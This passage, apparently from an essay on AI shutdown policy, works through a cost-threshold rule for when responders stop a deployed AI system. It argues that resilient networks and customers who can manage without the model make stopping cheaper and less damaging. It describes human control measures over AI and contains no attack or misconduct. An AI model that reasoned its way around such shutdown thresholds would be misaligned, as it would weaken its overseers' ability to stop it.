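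The two approaches also support each other. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic stop if they know people will still have food, medicine and power. Under the rule, better-defended networks might cut L from $2 billion to $200 million, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 9% and give responders more reason to try a milder step. If customers could also manage without the model for a day, cutting C from $20 million to $2 million, the threshold would drop back to 1%. The developer would then stop the system as readily as before, but a false stop or a late one would do a tenth of the damage.
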